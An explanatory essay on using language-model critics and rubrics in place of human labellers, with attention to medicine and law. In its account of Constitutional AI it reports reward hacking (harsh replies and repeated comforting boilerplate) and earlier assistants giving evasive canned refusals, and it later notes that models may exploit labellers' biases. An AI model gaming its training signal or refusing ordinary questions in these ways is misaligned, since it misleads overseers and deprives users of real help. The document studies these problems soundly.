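# Replacing human feedback with model-written critiques, and when this can be trusted in medicine and law

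## How model critiques came to replace human labels

A critic is a language model that judges another model's output against written principles. Researchers also call it a judge, a grader, an autograder or a verifier, and the model being judged is called the policy model. Developers use critics to test policy models, to screen answers before users see them, and to produce the training signal for policy models. People once did all of this work by reading outputs and labelling the better ones, and they still do much of it. Cheap critics are very attractive in medicine and law, where the people qualified to label are clinicians and lawyers, whose time is expensive. But an unreliable critic can also do great damage in these fields, because an error it misses can reach a patient or a client.

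### Training on human preferences

Critics first took over labelling within a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A person, usually a paid crowdworker, sees two outputs that the policy model produced for the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers typically collect tens of thousands of such choices and train a second model, the preference model, to predict them. The preference model reads one output at a time and returns a number, r. In the usual formulation, the difference between two such numbers fixes the probability that a person would prefer output A to output B:

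P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If one scores 2 points higher, its chance is about 88 percent. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy model by trial and error so that its outputs score higher.

The reward in RLHF therefore already comes from a model that stands in for the people who supplied the labels. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, made this observation in *Constitutional AI* and had a model supply some of the labels as well.

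Efficiency was one reason for the change. Anyone can also read a page of principles, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and state the overall objective they define. The new method also lets researchers change the objective by editing a text instead of collecting a new round of labels, as RLHF requires. Finally, the researchers wanted to fix a fault in their earlier assistant, which they had trained on human labels. It often gave canned refusals to sensitive questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts.

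### Constitutional AI, step by step

A principle is a general written rule for good outputs, such as "do not give dangerous advice", and a constitution is a set of principles. Bai and colleagues say their constitution has "of order ten" principles, though they list sixteen for each of the two stages of training. They say they chose the principles in an ad hoc way, for research purposes.

The first stage is supervised learning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. It begins with an assistant that RLHF has trained only to be helpful. The researchers gave this assistant prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the assistant said that a certain app, which it had made up, would do it. The researchers then picked a principle at random and asked the assistant to critique its reply, in this case by identifying ways in which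 it was harmful, unethical or illegal. The assistant wrote that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The researchers then asked it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advised against the hacking and warned of legal trouble.

The same cycle can run again on the revised reply, with a new principle. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of these, and a model had generated the rest. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model, which has learned only to continue text, on the prompts paired with the revisions from all four rounds. They also included ordinary helpful answers so that the model would stay useful.

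The researchers found many of the critiques inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were usually more harmless anyway. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery shop. In the first revision, the model already refuses and suggests food banks. By the fourth round, it objects that the discussion of illegality may be too intense for young children, whom the user never mentioned. One of the sixteen principles concerns suitability for children, and the random draw presumably selected it for this round. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked for a revision directly, small models did worse and large models did about as well as with critiques. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But if a revision can improve while the critique behind it is wrong, readers should be careful about treating the critique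 as an explanation.

In the second stage a critic replaces the human labeller. The model from the first stage produces two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate model, which Bai and colleagues call the feedback model, receives the conversation, the two answers as options A and B, and one principle drawn at random. One such principle asks for the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. In the basic version this critic writes no verdict at all. The researchers read off the probability that it assigns to each option and normalise:

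p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

The value p becomes the label, so a label of 0.7 means the critic gave A a 70 percent chance of being better. These graded labels worked much better than labels of only 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the critic's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that options it gave a 70 percent chance were correct roughly 70 percent of the time. In a variant, the critic first reasoned in writing, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The resulting values of p tended to be close to 0 or 1, and the researchers had to clamp them to the range from 0.4 to 0.6 to stop the policy model from learning extreme responses.

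They mixed 182,831 of these machine-labelled comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one preference model on both sets, and ran reinforcement learning exactly as in RLHF. RLHF with a model's preferences in place of human ones is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

### What the experiments found

Bai and colleagues first checked whether a model could label answers. They assembled 438 pairs of answers and ranked each pair themselves. Earlier work supplied 221 of the pairs, and models by then picked the better answer in well over 90 percent of those. The researchers wrote the other 217 to be harder, mostly with subtle harms, and included cases in which an evasive answer should rank below a harmless and helpful one. Language models that reasoned in writing first were becoming competitive with preference models trained on several hundred thousand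 human labels, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters, the largest size in the experiment, would match them. This is decent evidence that a model can recognise rudeness or incitement in everyday conversation, but no evidence that it can recognise a wrong drug dose, because the test measured agreement with the researchers' own ranking of general chat.

The main test compared the trained assistants. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations in which two models answered at every turn, and marked the answer they preferred. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, across 24 snapshots of models at different points in training. The researchers converted the results into Elo scores, a rating system also used in chess. The assistants trained with AI labels for harmlessness were significantly more harmless than those trained on human labels,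 and less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. A model that had been through only the first stage was more harmful than the assistant trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Written critiques alone therefore did not match the human-labelled baseline, and the method surpassed it only after the second stage, which used pairwise choices.

That comparison was not quite like for like, because crowdworkers followed different instructions at the two stages. Those who supplied the original human labels chose the more harmless answer, which was often the more evasive one. Those who rated the finished assistants were told that, when two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained itself to one that was evasive. The human-labelled assistant was in effect trained to one standard and judged by another, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that its preference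 model probably rewarded evasiveness. They did not gather fresh human labels under the new instruction, so some of the advantage may come from the better instruction and not from the change of labeller. A defender of the method could reply that making instructions easy to change is one of its advantages, since a developer can rewrite a principle in a minute.

Bai and colleagues also found that assistants trained for too long became harsh in response to harmful prompts, or attached the same comforting boilerplate to most of their replies, telling users that they were valued and cared for. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the training score rises without an improvement in the quality it was meant to measure.

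The critic replaced only the harmlessness labels. People supplied all 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, the feedback that had made the starting assistant helpful, the worked examples that showed the models how to critique and compare, and the final ratings. Bai and colleagues expected that helpfulness training could eventually do without human labels too, but they left that to later work. The distinction matters in medicine and law because a patient or a client mostly needs an answer to be right. Of the sixteen principles in the second stage, two mention honesty and none covers factual accuracy. In the 2022 experiment, crowdworkers judged whether answers were correct, if anyone did.

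### Three formats of judgment

A critic can deliver its judgment as a pairwise choice, a score, or a pass or fail. Bai and colleagues used all three. They used pairwise choices for the comparisons in the second stage. To track harmfulness during training, they fine-tuned a model to predict the score from 0 to 4 that a crowdworker would give a whole conversation. In a side experiment, they gave models 254 conversations and asked for a pass-or-fail judgment on whether the assistant had behaved ethically or harmfully.

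The format of a critique affects what the critic can miss. Suppose a patient taking the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. Taking both raises the risk of bleeding. If two answers both leave this out, a pairwise critic still has to pick a winner, and may pick the better written of two dangerous answers. A critic that scores each answer can mark both down, but everyone who scores has to mean the same thing by a 3, and Bai and colleagues caution that crowdworkers may each use a 0-to-4 scale differently. A pass-or-fail judgment on the single question "does the answer warn of bleeding?" is the easiest to compare with a pharmacist's, but it doesn't distinguish a clumsy warning from a clear one.

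### From shared principles to rubrics

RLAIF spread quickly and is now a default method for training language models after their initial pass over large bodies of text, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It spread largely because it is cheaper than human labeling. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. Human labels are therefore at least a hundred times as expensive, and the gap is presumably wider when the labeler is a physician or lawyer.

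Leading AI companies still treat their stocks of human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, so careful collection and filtering can yield a reliable signal, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. When a critic model gets something wrong, it tends to do so the same way every time, so training builds the error into the policy model, and collecting more labels from the same critic does not help.

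Lambert dates reliable judging by language models to the generation of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Earlier models were too erratic to be used for much supervision. Developers used to infer a critic's preference from the probabilities it gave two answer letters, as Bai and colleagues did. Now they more commonly let the critic write out its reasoning before it answers. This kind of critic can also score a single output without comparing it to another.

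A general principle doesn't specify exactly what a critic should look for when it scores an output directly, so from late 2024 developers increasingly used rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring an output. The critic usually judges each criterion as met or not met. Unlike a constitution, which applies the same few principles to every prompt, an instance-specific rubric is written for one question. Lambert reproduces one for a request that a museum curator might make, for five mysterious artefacts from different cultures and periods. Five of its ten criteria are hard rules, such as naming exactly five artefacts, and the other five are softer demands, such as clear organisation.

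Models often write the rubrics too. Lambert reproduces a prompt for science questions that asks a model to write 7 to 20 criteria per question. Essential, important and optional criteria carry weights from 1 to 5, and common pitfalls carry −1 or −2. The model also receives a reference answer, an ideal answer that shows which facts matter. When a critic scores outputs, developers may also give it a reference answer from an expert to compare them with.

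For the patient on warfarin, a rubric might give 5 points for a warning about bleeding and 3 for advice to ask the prescriber before taking anything, and take off 2 for a suggestion to stop the warfarin. One simple way to score an answer is to add up the points for the criteria that apply and divide by the total of the positive points. An answer that gives the warning but also suggests stopping the warfarin then scores (5 − 2) / 8, or about 0.38. Whoever sets the points has already made the medical judgment of whether such an answer deserves anything above zero.

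Developers now use rubric scores directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, and Lambert reports meaningful gains in skills such as scientific reasoning and factuality.

### Anthropic's constitution today

Anthropic has meanwhile moved the other way, towards more general guidance. Its earlier constitution for Claude, its family of models, was a list of standalone principles. In January 2026 the company replaced it with *Claude's Constitution*, a long explanatory document addressed mainly to Claude itself. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) prefer to cultivate judgment and give reasons, but they keep firm rules for a small number of cases. They argue that training a model on a narrow rule can teach it more than intended. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even where this does not serve the person, might learn a general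 habit of protecting itself from blame.

The constitution still serves the purpose that the sixteen principles served in 2022, and does much more. Anthropic says it uses the constitution at various stages of training, an approach that grew out of the Constitutional AI techniques it has applied to Claude since 2023. Claude uses the text to generate several kinds of training data: material that helps a model learn the constitution, conversations to which it might be relevant, responses in line with it, and rankings of possible responses. The rankings evolved directly from the pairwise choices in the original second stage. The company's announcement gives no figures for the weight of these rankings relative to human labels and reports no experiment like the 2022 crowdworker comparisons, so it shows that the practice continues but not how well it works.

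More specific instructions, including some on medical advice, are in separate guidelines that are subordinate to the constitution. Askell and colleagues also concede that relying on judgment has a drawback, because violations of a clear rule are easier to identify. They consider firm rules most appropriate where errors are so serious that people need to be able to predict and evaluate what a model does. Much of medicine and law seems to fit that description.

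## What a critic takes over from human labellers and what it does not

A pharmacist who marks an answer about warfarin and ibuprofen as unsafe does several jobs. She applies the standard that advice should not expose a patient to serious bleeding. She also draws on her own knowledge of the subject, because the answer may never mention that the two drugs interact. Her mistakes don't come from the policy model, so they are unlikely to fall on exactly the cases it gets wrong. If a colleague marks the same answer as acceptable, the two labels show that competent people disagree about it. Because she has a name and a licence, someone can ask her to justify her judgment.

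There is good evidence that critics can apply a standard. Whether they have the necessary knowledge depends heavily on the task. Several critics together can partly indicate where people disagree, but no critic can be held accountable for a verdict.

The crowdworkers whom Bai and colleagues replaced did much less than the pharmacist. They judged whether a reply was harmful, which most adults can do without training. Early successes with critics are therefore mainly evidence about how well critics apply a standard.

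### Applying a standard

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) compared human and machine labels more directly than Bai and colleagues had. It covered three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. The researchers took pairs of outputs that people had already chosen between in existing datasets, and had a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, choose as well. The model judged each pair twice, in opposite orders, because critics tend to favour an answer for its position. The researchers then trained one preference model on the human labels and another on the machine labels, and used each to train a much smaller policy model.

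Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF summaries to those of a baseline trained without reinforcement learning 71 percent of the time, and the RLHF summaries 73 percent of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63 and 64 percent. Neither difference between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two methods directly, they preferred them about equally. On the third task, they rated 88 percent of the RLAIF replies harmless, against 76 percent for RLHF and 64 percent for the baseline.

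Lee and colleagues tested the critic only on pairs of summaries where the human labeller had been highly confident, and it chose the same summary as the labeller in 78 percent of them. Earlier researchers had estimated that people agree with one another on 73 to 77 percent of pairs in this dataset, but restricting the test to high-confidence pairs makes the critic look better in this comparison. With the best prompts, the critic's agreement with human labellers was 69 percent for helpfulness and 72 percent for harmlessness.

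Agreement on summaries fell to 63 percent when the critic was as small as the policy model. Evaluators still preferred the policy model trained on this critic's labels to the baseline 68 percent of the time, which was not significantly worse than the result with the large critic. Many of the small critic's errors were presumably random and cancelled out over thousands of labels. Systematic errors would not cancel out, and Lambert regards these as the typical weakness of AI labels.

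All three tasks require judgments that an ordinary reader can make from the text. Lee and colleagues did not extend their conclusion to medicine or law. They wrote that the gold standard in such fields should be human experts trained to assign preferences according to strict policies.

### How much of the gain came from a stronger critic

Even if a critic improves a policy model, there may be a better way to use the critic. Many open models of 2023 first learned to imitate answers written by a teacher model, often GPT-3.5, and then went through reinforcement learning on preferences from a critic, often the stronger GPT-4. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if GPT-4 instead writes the answers for the model to imitate.

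They tried this on several families of base models, using the same set of prompts for each. For the two-step method, they used 10 percent of the prompts for imitation and the rest for AI feedback. They scored each trained model by how often an evaluator preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, an older model, on 805 instructions. The evaluator was the same model as the critic and used the same prompt, which ought to have favoured training on the critic's preferences.

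For most base models trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers, feedback from GPT-4 raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But imitating GPT-4's answers did as well or better in every case, and feedback from GPT-4 then added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

One likely reason is that feedback mostly teaches the student model to favour the better answers it already produces, while a demonstration can show it something better. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of 100 possible answers, in which the teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Feedback improved the student, but imitating the teacher improved it more.

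Much of the apparent benefit of judging therefore came from transferring ability from a stronger model to a weaker one. This transfer is impossible when no stronger model is available to act as critic. Sharma and colleagues caution against applying the finding to human feedback, because people often write mediocre demonstrations but can still recognise good answers. However, a critic does not always have to be stronger than the model it trains. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, a model scored answers from 1 to 10 to provide the rewards for its own training, and evaluators preferred the trained version to the original 66 percent of the time.

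Later work also suggests that the strongest critic is not always the best one. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) found that feedback from a small model specialised for the task matched or beat human feedback. In some cases, a critic with only 125 million parameters gave more useful preferences than GPT-4 given only a prompt. According to Lambert, the best results on broader tests that include reasoning come from sending a set of difficult cases to people and most of the rest to a model. This requires knowing in advance which cases are difficult.

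### From crowdworkers to experts

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested whether a critic that agrees with laypeople also agrees with professionals. They wrote 25 prompts on dietetics and 25 on mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each prompt in their own field and explained why. The critic, GPT-4, and ten lay users per field, recruited online, did the same. In a variant, the researchers told the critic to act as an expert in the field.

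| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Critic with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Critic told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Critic with lay users | 80% | 80% |

A coin toss would agree about 50 percent of the time, so 60 percent is poor. The critic agreed with lay users considerably more often than with experts, and telling it to act as an expert lowered its agreement with lay users to 76 percent. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that developers had trained such models mainly on lay preferences, but did not test this. They report the difference between lay users and experts as highly significant. However, all the critic's percentages are multiples of 4, as they would be if the researchers counted one verdict for each of the 25 prompts. In that case, the difference is four or five prompts per field.

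The written explanations are more informative. A psychologist called one answer harmful because it told the person what they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. A dietitian wanted an answer about diabetes to stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet. The critic often missed problems of this kind and tended to repeat details from the prompt or the answer. It also favoured longer, more detailed answers, while the experts often wanted short ones that a client could follow.

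Preferring longer answers and failing to recognise dangerous advice are different failures. The first concerns the standard used to judge answers, and the critic in this study had no clinical principles to follow. A developer could add the principle that a short, clear answer is better than an exhaustive one. But a principle such as "do not give dangerous advice" does not help a critic that fails to recognise the danger.

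More recent studies find critics closer to experts than to laypeople, at least in judging emotional support. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings of 200 conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another responds. Three experts, three language models and a larger group of crowdworkers answered 21 questions from four written frameworks, such as how far the supporter gave unsolicited advice. The study measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The median kappa was 0.58 among the experts and 0.60 between the experts and the critic, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Crowdworkers were less reliable.

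This does not mean that the critic outperformed the experts, because Kumar and colleagues compared it with the median of three expert ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's rating. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) gives the same warning about its own, similar results. On three qualities of emotional support, two critics reached kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the average of two experts, while lay raters reached 0.41 to 0.53.

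Several things could explain the contrast with Szymanski and colleagues' results. The critics were newer, and Kumar and colleagues gave theirs defined questions with worked examples. Signs of empathy are also mostly visible in the text, unlike the danger of a diet. No study here separates these explanations, but Kumar and colleagues' results show that visibility matters. Experts agreed well on whether a supporter explored the other person's experiences (median kappa 0.76), but much less on whether a reply communicated an understanding of them (0.29).

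A study of medical answers shows a related pattern, in which model critics caught false statements more reliably than missing content. *Artificial Authority*, a Mayo Clinic review (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), describes the study, by Diekmann and colleagues, in which five open models judged 1,080 answers to patients' questions. The models matched the expert label for agreement with scientific consensus about 98 percent of the time, though a high figure was easy to reach because few answers had serious faults. They also caught almost all of 35 deliberately falsified answers. For missing content, they matched the expert label only 68 percent of the time on average, and one model did so only 13 percent of the time. Omissions are not visible on the page, so a critic can notice one only if it has some idea of what a complete answer would contain.

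### When checking is easier than producing

The main theoretical argument for critics is that a model can recognise a good answer more easily than it can write one. If so, a critic could supervise a policy model as capable as itself, or even a stronger one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument by analogy with computational complexity theory. One of its test tasks shows the argument's appeal. The model receives a logical formula with nine true-or-false variables and has to find values that satisfy every clause. There are 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and each extra variable doubles the number. Checking a proposed solution takes only one pass through the clauses, and a single unsatisfied clause proves it wrong.

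Checking is easy in this case because the formula contains everything the checker needs. If an answer about ibuprofen leaves out the bleeding risk, a critic needs information from outside the answer to spot the omission, and a critic that has information about the interaction could probably have written the warning itself. A legal memo may also cite a real case for something the court never held. Without the judgment, the critic has to recall the holding correctly, as the memo's author had to. Checking may be easier again if the critic is given the judgment, because it then only has to compare two texts.

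A critic can detect some medical errors from the answer alone. If an answer states a patient's weight, a dose per kilogram and a total dose, a critic can check the multiplication without knowing anything about the drug. Judging whether the dose per kilogram is right for this patient requires knowledge of pharmacology. A critic might therefore be quite reliable at checking internal consistency and still endorse a dangerous prescription.

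Saunders and colleagues concede that evaluating an answer is not always easier than generating one. Judging a plan for dealing with climate change, for example, may require answering economic questions as hard as the original one. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models were often better at generating answers than at telling good ones from bad. Comparing two answers can also take a model more computation than writing one, because it has to read both. People usually find comparing easier, so intuitions from human labelling may be misleading here.

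A critique can also be useful without being a reliable check. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model writes a critique that a stronger model uses to revise its answer. The stronger model improves even when the critique gives only a general direction, without analysing the errors in detail. Presumably the stronger model supplies the missing knowledge itself. Weak critics are therefore useful in training, but this result does not show that a pharmacist could rely on them to identify which answers are safe.

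### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

Even a critic that has the relevant knowledge may leave a flaw out of its written critique. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise one aspect of a passage, to say whether a summary contained a flaw, and to write a critique of the summary. They then compared the last two abilities.

The model wrote two summaries for the same question. In one condition, the researchers kept the summary that the model assigned a lower probability of containing a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each summary, people judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious flaw. If choosing by probability yields better summaries than choosing by critique, the model has information about quality that its critiques leave out.

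Choosing by probability did yield better summaries, and the difference stayed roughly constant as models became more capable. The result was similar for logical formulas, but critiques did better than probabilities for addition and reading comprehension, so the gap depends on the task. Unstated objections may not account for all of it, since Saunders and colleagues note that a model could pick up on clues to quality, such as writing style, without identifying a flaw. The models also date from 2022 and were trained only by imitation, so the gap may be much larger or smaller in current critics.

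The finding still means that a doctor who reads a critique with no serious objection cannot conclude that the model gave the answer a low probability of being flawed. Developers can record that probability, or a score, alongside the written reasons and send a case to a person when the two conflict.

Human labellers miss flaws too. In another experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Other labellers found the intended flaw 27 percent of the time on their own and 45 percent with a model's critiques. This is decent evidence that critics can help labellers. The results also mean that a critic could match human labellers on such a task and still miss most of the flaws.

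### Independent errors

Human labellers make mistakes through haste or ignorance, and the causes have little to do with the policy model. A critic has often been trained on much the same text as the policy model, so both may have learned the same falsehood. Genovese and colleagues point out that a model that can produce a flawed recommendation may also endorse one. Written principles do little to fix this, because they list what the critic should look for without supplying the correct facts.

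The independence of human labellers also has limits. Saunders and colleagues warn that a model trained on hasty human judgments may learn to exploit human biases by giving answers that look good but are systematically wrong. Lee and colleagues found that both RLAIF and RLHF made outputs longer, which may have swayed the evaluators, although both methods still beat the baseline after a correction for length.

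Lee and colleagues combined labels from people and critics and saw no improvement over human labels alone. If people and critics made different mistakes, one might expect a mixture to work better than either kind alone. The result is weak evidence against this idea, because Lee and colleagues believe that other ways of combining the labels could still help.

### Disagreement and accountability

When several experts label the same answer, their disagreement is informative. For example, two competent lawyers may read an ambiguous clause differently, and a client would want to know that. The experts in Szymanski and colleagues' study disagreed on about a quarter of the choices. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats such disagreement as worth studying, not merely as noise, and cites earlier work showing that a majority vote can erase important differences between labellers.

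Critics reproduce some of this pattern. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the critic tended to agree with experts on the questions where experts agreed with one another, with a correlation across questions of 0.67, compared with 0.17 for crowdworkers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) similarly finds that models and people agree less on tasks where people agree less among themselves. In an experiment it reports, crowdworkers labelled the 10 texts on which several models agreed most and the 10 on which those models agreed least. Two randomly drawn crowdworker labels were 14 percentage points more likely to differ in the second group.

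Disagreement among several models can help identify contested cases. A single verdict from one critic doesn't provide this information. If the critic gives an answer a 60 percent chance of being acceptable, four lawyers in ten may reject the answer, or all ten may accept it and the critic is unsure. Readers also can't tell from the number what any dissenting lawyers would object to.

Crowdworkers were hardly accountable for their labels, since they were usually anonymous and nobody expected them to defend their choices, so RLAIF gave up little accountability by replacing them. Replacing a clinician gives up more. Genovese and colleagues stress that models have neither moral accountability nor a real stake in the outcome, and warn of a chain in which unverified systems certify one another. A named clinician or lawyer can still take responsibility for the written principles and for the decision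 to rely on a critic. But she cannot vouch for an individual verdict without examining the case herself, which takes up much of the time the critic was supposed to save.

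## Turning written principles into criteria a critic can apply

A clinician can take responsibility for the principle "be safe", but it gives a critic little guidance. Suppose a 58-year-old man writes that his chest has felt tight for an hour and the ache has spread to his left arm. He asks which antacid to take. A critic with only this principle must infer that these symptoms may mean a heart attack, that delay is dangerous, and that a safe answer sends him to hospital. If it misses any of these points, it may approve a careful and polite comparison of antacids.

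A doctor can take the steps in advance. She first names the harm that matters for this question, which is a delay in treating a heart attack. She then writes down what an answer must do to prevent it: tell the patient to seek emergency care for chest pain. Finally, she decides what counts. "See a doctor if it gets worse" mentions medical care but keeps the man at home, so she words the criterion to exclude it. Her rubric might look like this:

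| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the patient to call emergency services now, without waiting to see whether the pain passes | +10 |
| Says that the symptoms could mean a heart attack | +3 |
| Tells him not to drive himself to hospital | +2 |
| Suggests trying an antacid first | −10 |

The critic now needs much less medical knowledge, because it mainly compares the answer with four sentences. The first criterion also makes it check for something the answer may have omitted, and critics tend to detect omissions less reliably than false statements. But the doctor now supplies the knowledge, so the critic will probably miss whatever she leaves out.

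### General or question-specific criteria

The first criterion would be wrong for a healthy teenager whose chest hurts only when he presses on a bruised rib. General criteria take less work to write because one list covers every question, but the critic must then decide what each criterion requires in a given case.

Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GradeLegal*, measured how much specific guidance helps. They had 27 language models grade German law students' solutions to one criminal-law case (71 scripts) and one public-law case (16 scripts) on a scale from 0 to 18. They gave each model four prompts. The first only told the model to grade, and the other three added task instructions and either a grading scheme that lists which elements earn which points, a reference answer, or both. They compared the models' grades with human grades using quadratic weighted kappa, a form of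 Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

| Critic and subject | Bare prompt | Grading scheme | Reference answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, criminal law | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5, public law | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.1, criminal law | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
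| GPT-5.1, public law | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The grading scheme helped GPT-5 more than the more detailed reference answer did. This held even in criminal law, where the human graders had worked from the reference answer and a legal expert wrote the scheme only later. Al Zubaer and colleagues conclude that structure matters more than detail. A critic using a reference answer has to infer what each element is worth, which a scheme states. But some of the gain over the bare prompt may come from the added task instructions.

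The same material made GPT-5.1 worse in both subjects. The paper describes performance as rising steadily with more information and doesn't explain this exception. GPT-5.2 reached 0.87 in public law with both documents, so newer models did not decline in general. But a developer who replaces a critic with its successor can't assume the old rubric will still help. The public-law figures are preliminary because they rest on 16 answers to a single case.

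Most other comparisons favour specific criteria too. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, reports that a grading scheme for the same public-law exam cut the spread between human graders from 5.25 points to 2.94. On four American law exams, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.66 to 0.80 without a rubric and at 0.78 to 0.93 with one. General criteria can still work if the critic also has a reference answer. With ten such criteria and a reference answer, one critic's grades for German case solutions correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human graders. General criteria alone seem to fail mainly because they contain nothing about the case.

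*PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal practice, gives an example of what a critic can overlook without specific criteria. A divorced couple who still lived together disputed lottery winnings. Without a rubric, the critic gave one answer 76.5 out of 80 points. With a rubric, it gave the same answer 49, partly because the answer did not address whether a serious misunderstanding made a receipt invalid. The researchers chose this example to support their argument, and the lower score is not necessarily the better one. But a lawyer can check each deduction, which she can't do when a score reflects only an overall impression.

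Experts can also combine the two kinds. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines them for a set of 649 Chinese legal questions. Legal experts first agreed on standards for eight recurring situations, such as urgent procedural risks and missing information. They then wrote about 19 criteria per question, deriving some from these standards and others from the facts of the case. Similarly, a hospital's doctors could derive the criterion about chest pain from a general standard for emergencies.

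### Yes-or-no or graded criteria

Chen and colleagues require each criterion to cover a single requirement and be answerable only with yes or no. "Explains the danger and sends the patient to hospital" would break the rule, because if an answer did only one of these, one rater would pass it and another would fail it.

Some evidence suggests that small, separate judgments make critics more consistent. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) built rubrics from the issues decided in 24,406 Korean court judgments. For each issue, the critic recorded whether an answer raised it and whether the answer reached the court's conclusion. In a second condition, the critic was given the full judgment and gave the answer one overall score from 0 to 10. Ten models acting as critics agreed with one another more when they judged issue by issue. However,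 the separate criteria may not explain all of the added agreement, because half of the points in that method depended on whether the answer had predicted the court's final order, which leaves little room for disagreement.

According to Nagl, raters generally agree more on yes-or-no criteria than on criteria with partial credit, but this is partly because coarse labels discard information, such as how clear a warning is. Splitting criteria into ever smaller pieces doesn't always help. As a compromise, Nagl suggests one step for each thing a good answer should do, with a few yes-or-no requirements under each.

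Even a yes-or-no criterion needs other verdicts. If the man with chest pain writes from a train, advice about driving does not apply, and a critic limited to yes or no will mark the answer down for omitting that advice. Nagl therefore keeps "not met" separate from "not applicable", "uncertain" and a technical failure of the check.

### Weights and penalties

Suppose the doctor expands her rubric to ten positive criteria worth 1 point each. An answer that leaves out emergency care but meets the other nine scores 90 percent. If she raises the emergency criterion to 10 points, the same answer scores 9 out of 19, or about 47 percent. The critic's verdicts are the same in both cases, so the drop comes entirely from the doctor's opinion of how much emergency care matters.

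Chen and colleagues had experts set each weight between −10 and 10. Shi and colleagues gave more weight to the reasoning that connects a legal rule to the facts than to the conclusion, the facts or the statutes. A developer could instead fit the weights statistically, so that the totals match experts' scores as closely as possible. Nagl objects that this changes the standard itself, so an examiner must review and adopt the result. The objection seems right, since if experts unknowingly reward long answers, the fitted weights would reflect that preference.

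Penalties make bad advice score lower than an omission. An answer that never mentions emergency care and one that recommends trying an antacid first both fail to earn the 10 points, but only the second also loses 10. The doctor must not penalize the same fault twice. If she added another deduction for "encourages delay", a single sentence about antacids would trigger both deductions. Chen and colleagues forbid criteria that assess the same point repeatedly.

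Ordinary code should calculate the total score, as Nagl recommends, because language models make mistakes in addition. Chen and colleagues' critic only decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

### Who drafts and who approves

Expert rubrics take a lot of time and money to write. PLawBench has 850 questions and about 12,500 rubric items, produced by 39 legal experts. One expert drafted each case, a second reviewed it blind, and senior experts settled disputes. Each question took three hours on average, or about 2,550 hours in total. That time includes writing the scenario and the reference answer, and PLawBench does not report how much of it went to the rubric. Chen and colleagues paid about $154,000 for reference answers and rubrics for 872 questions, or roughly $177 each. They kept 649 of the questions, so each one they kept cost about $237.

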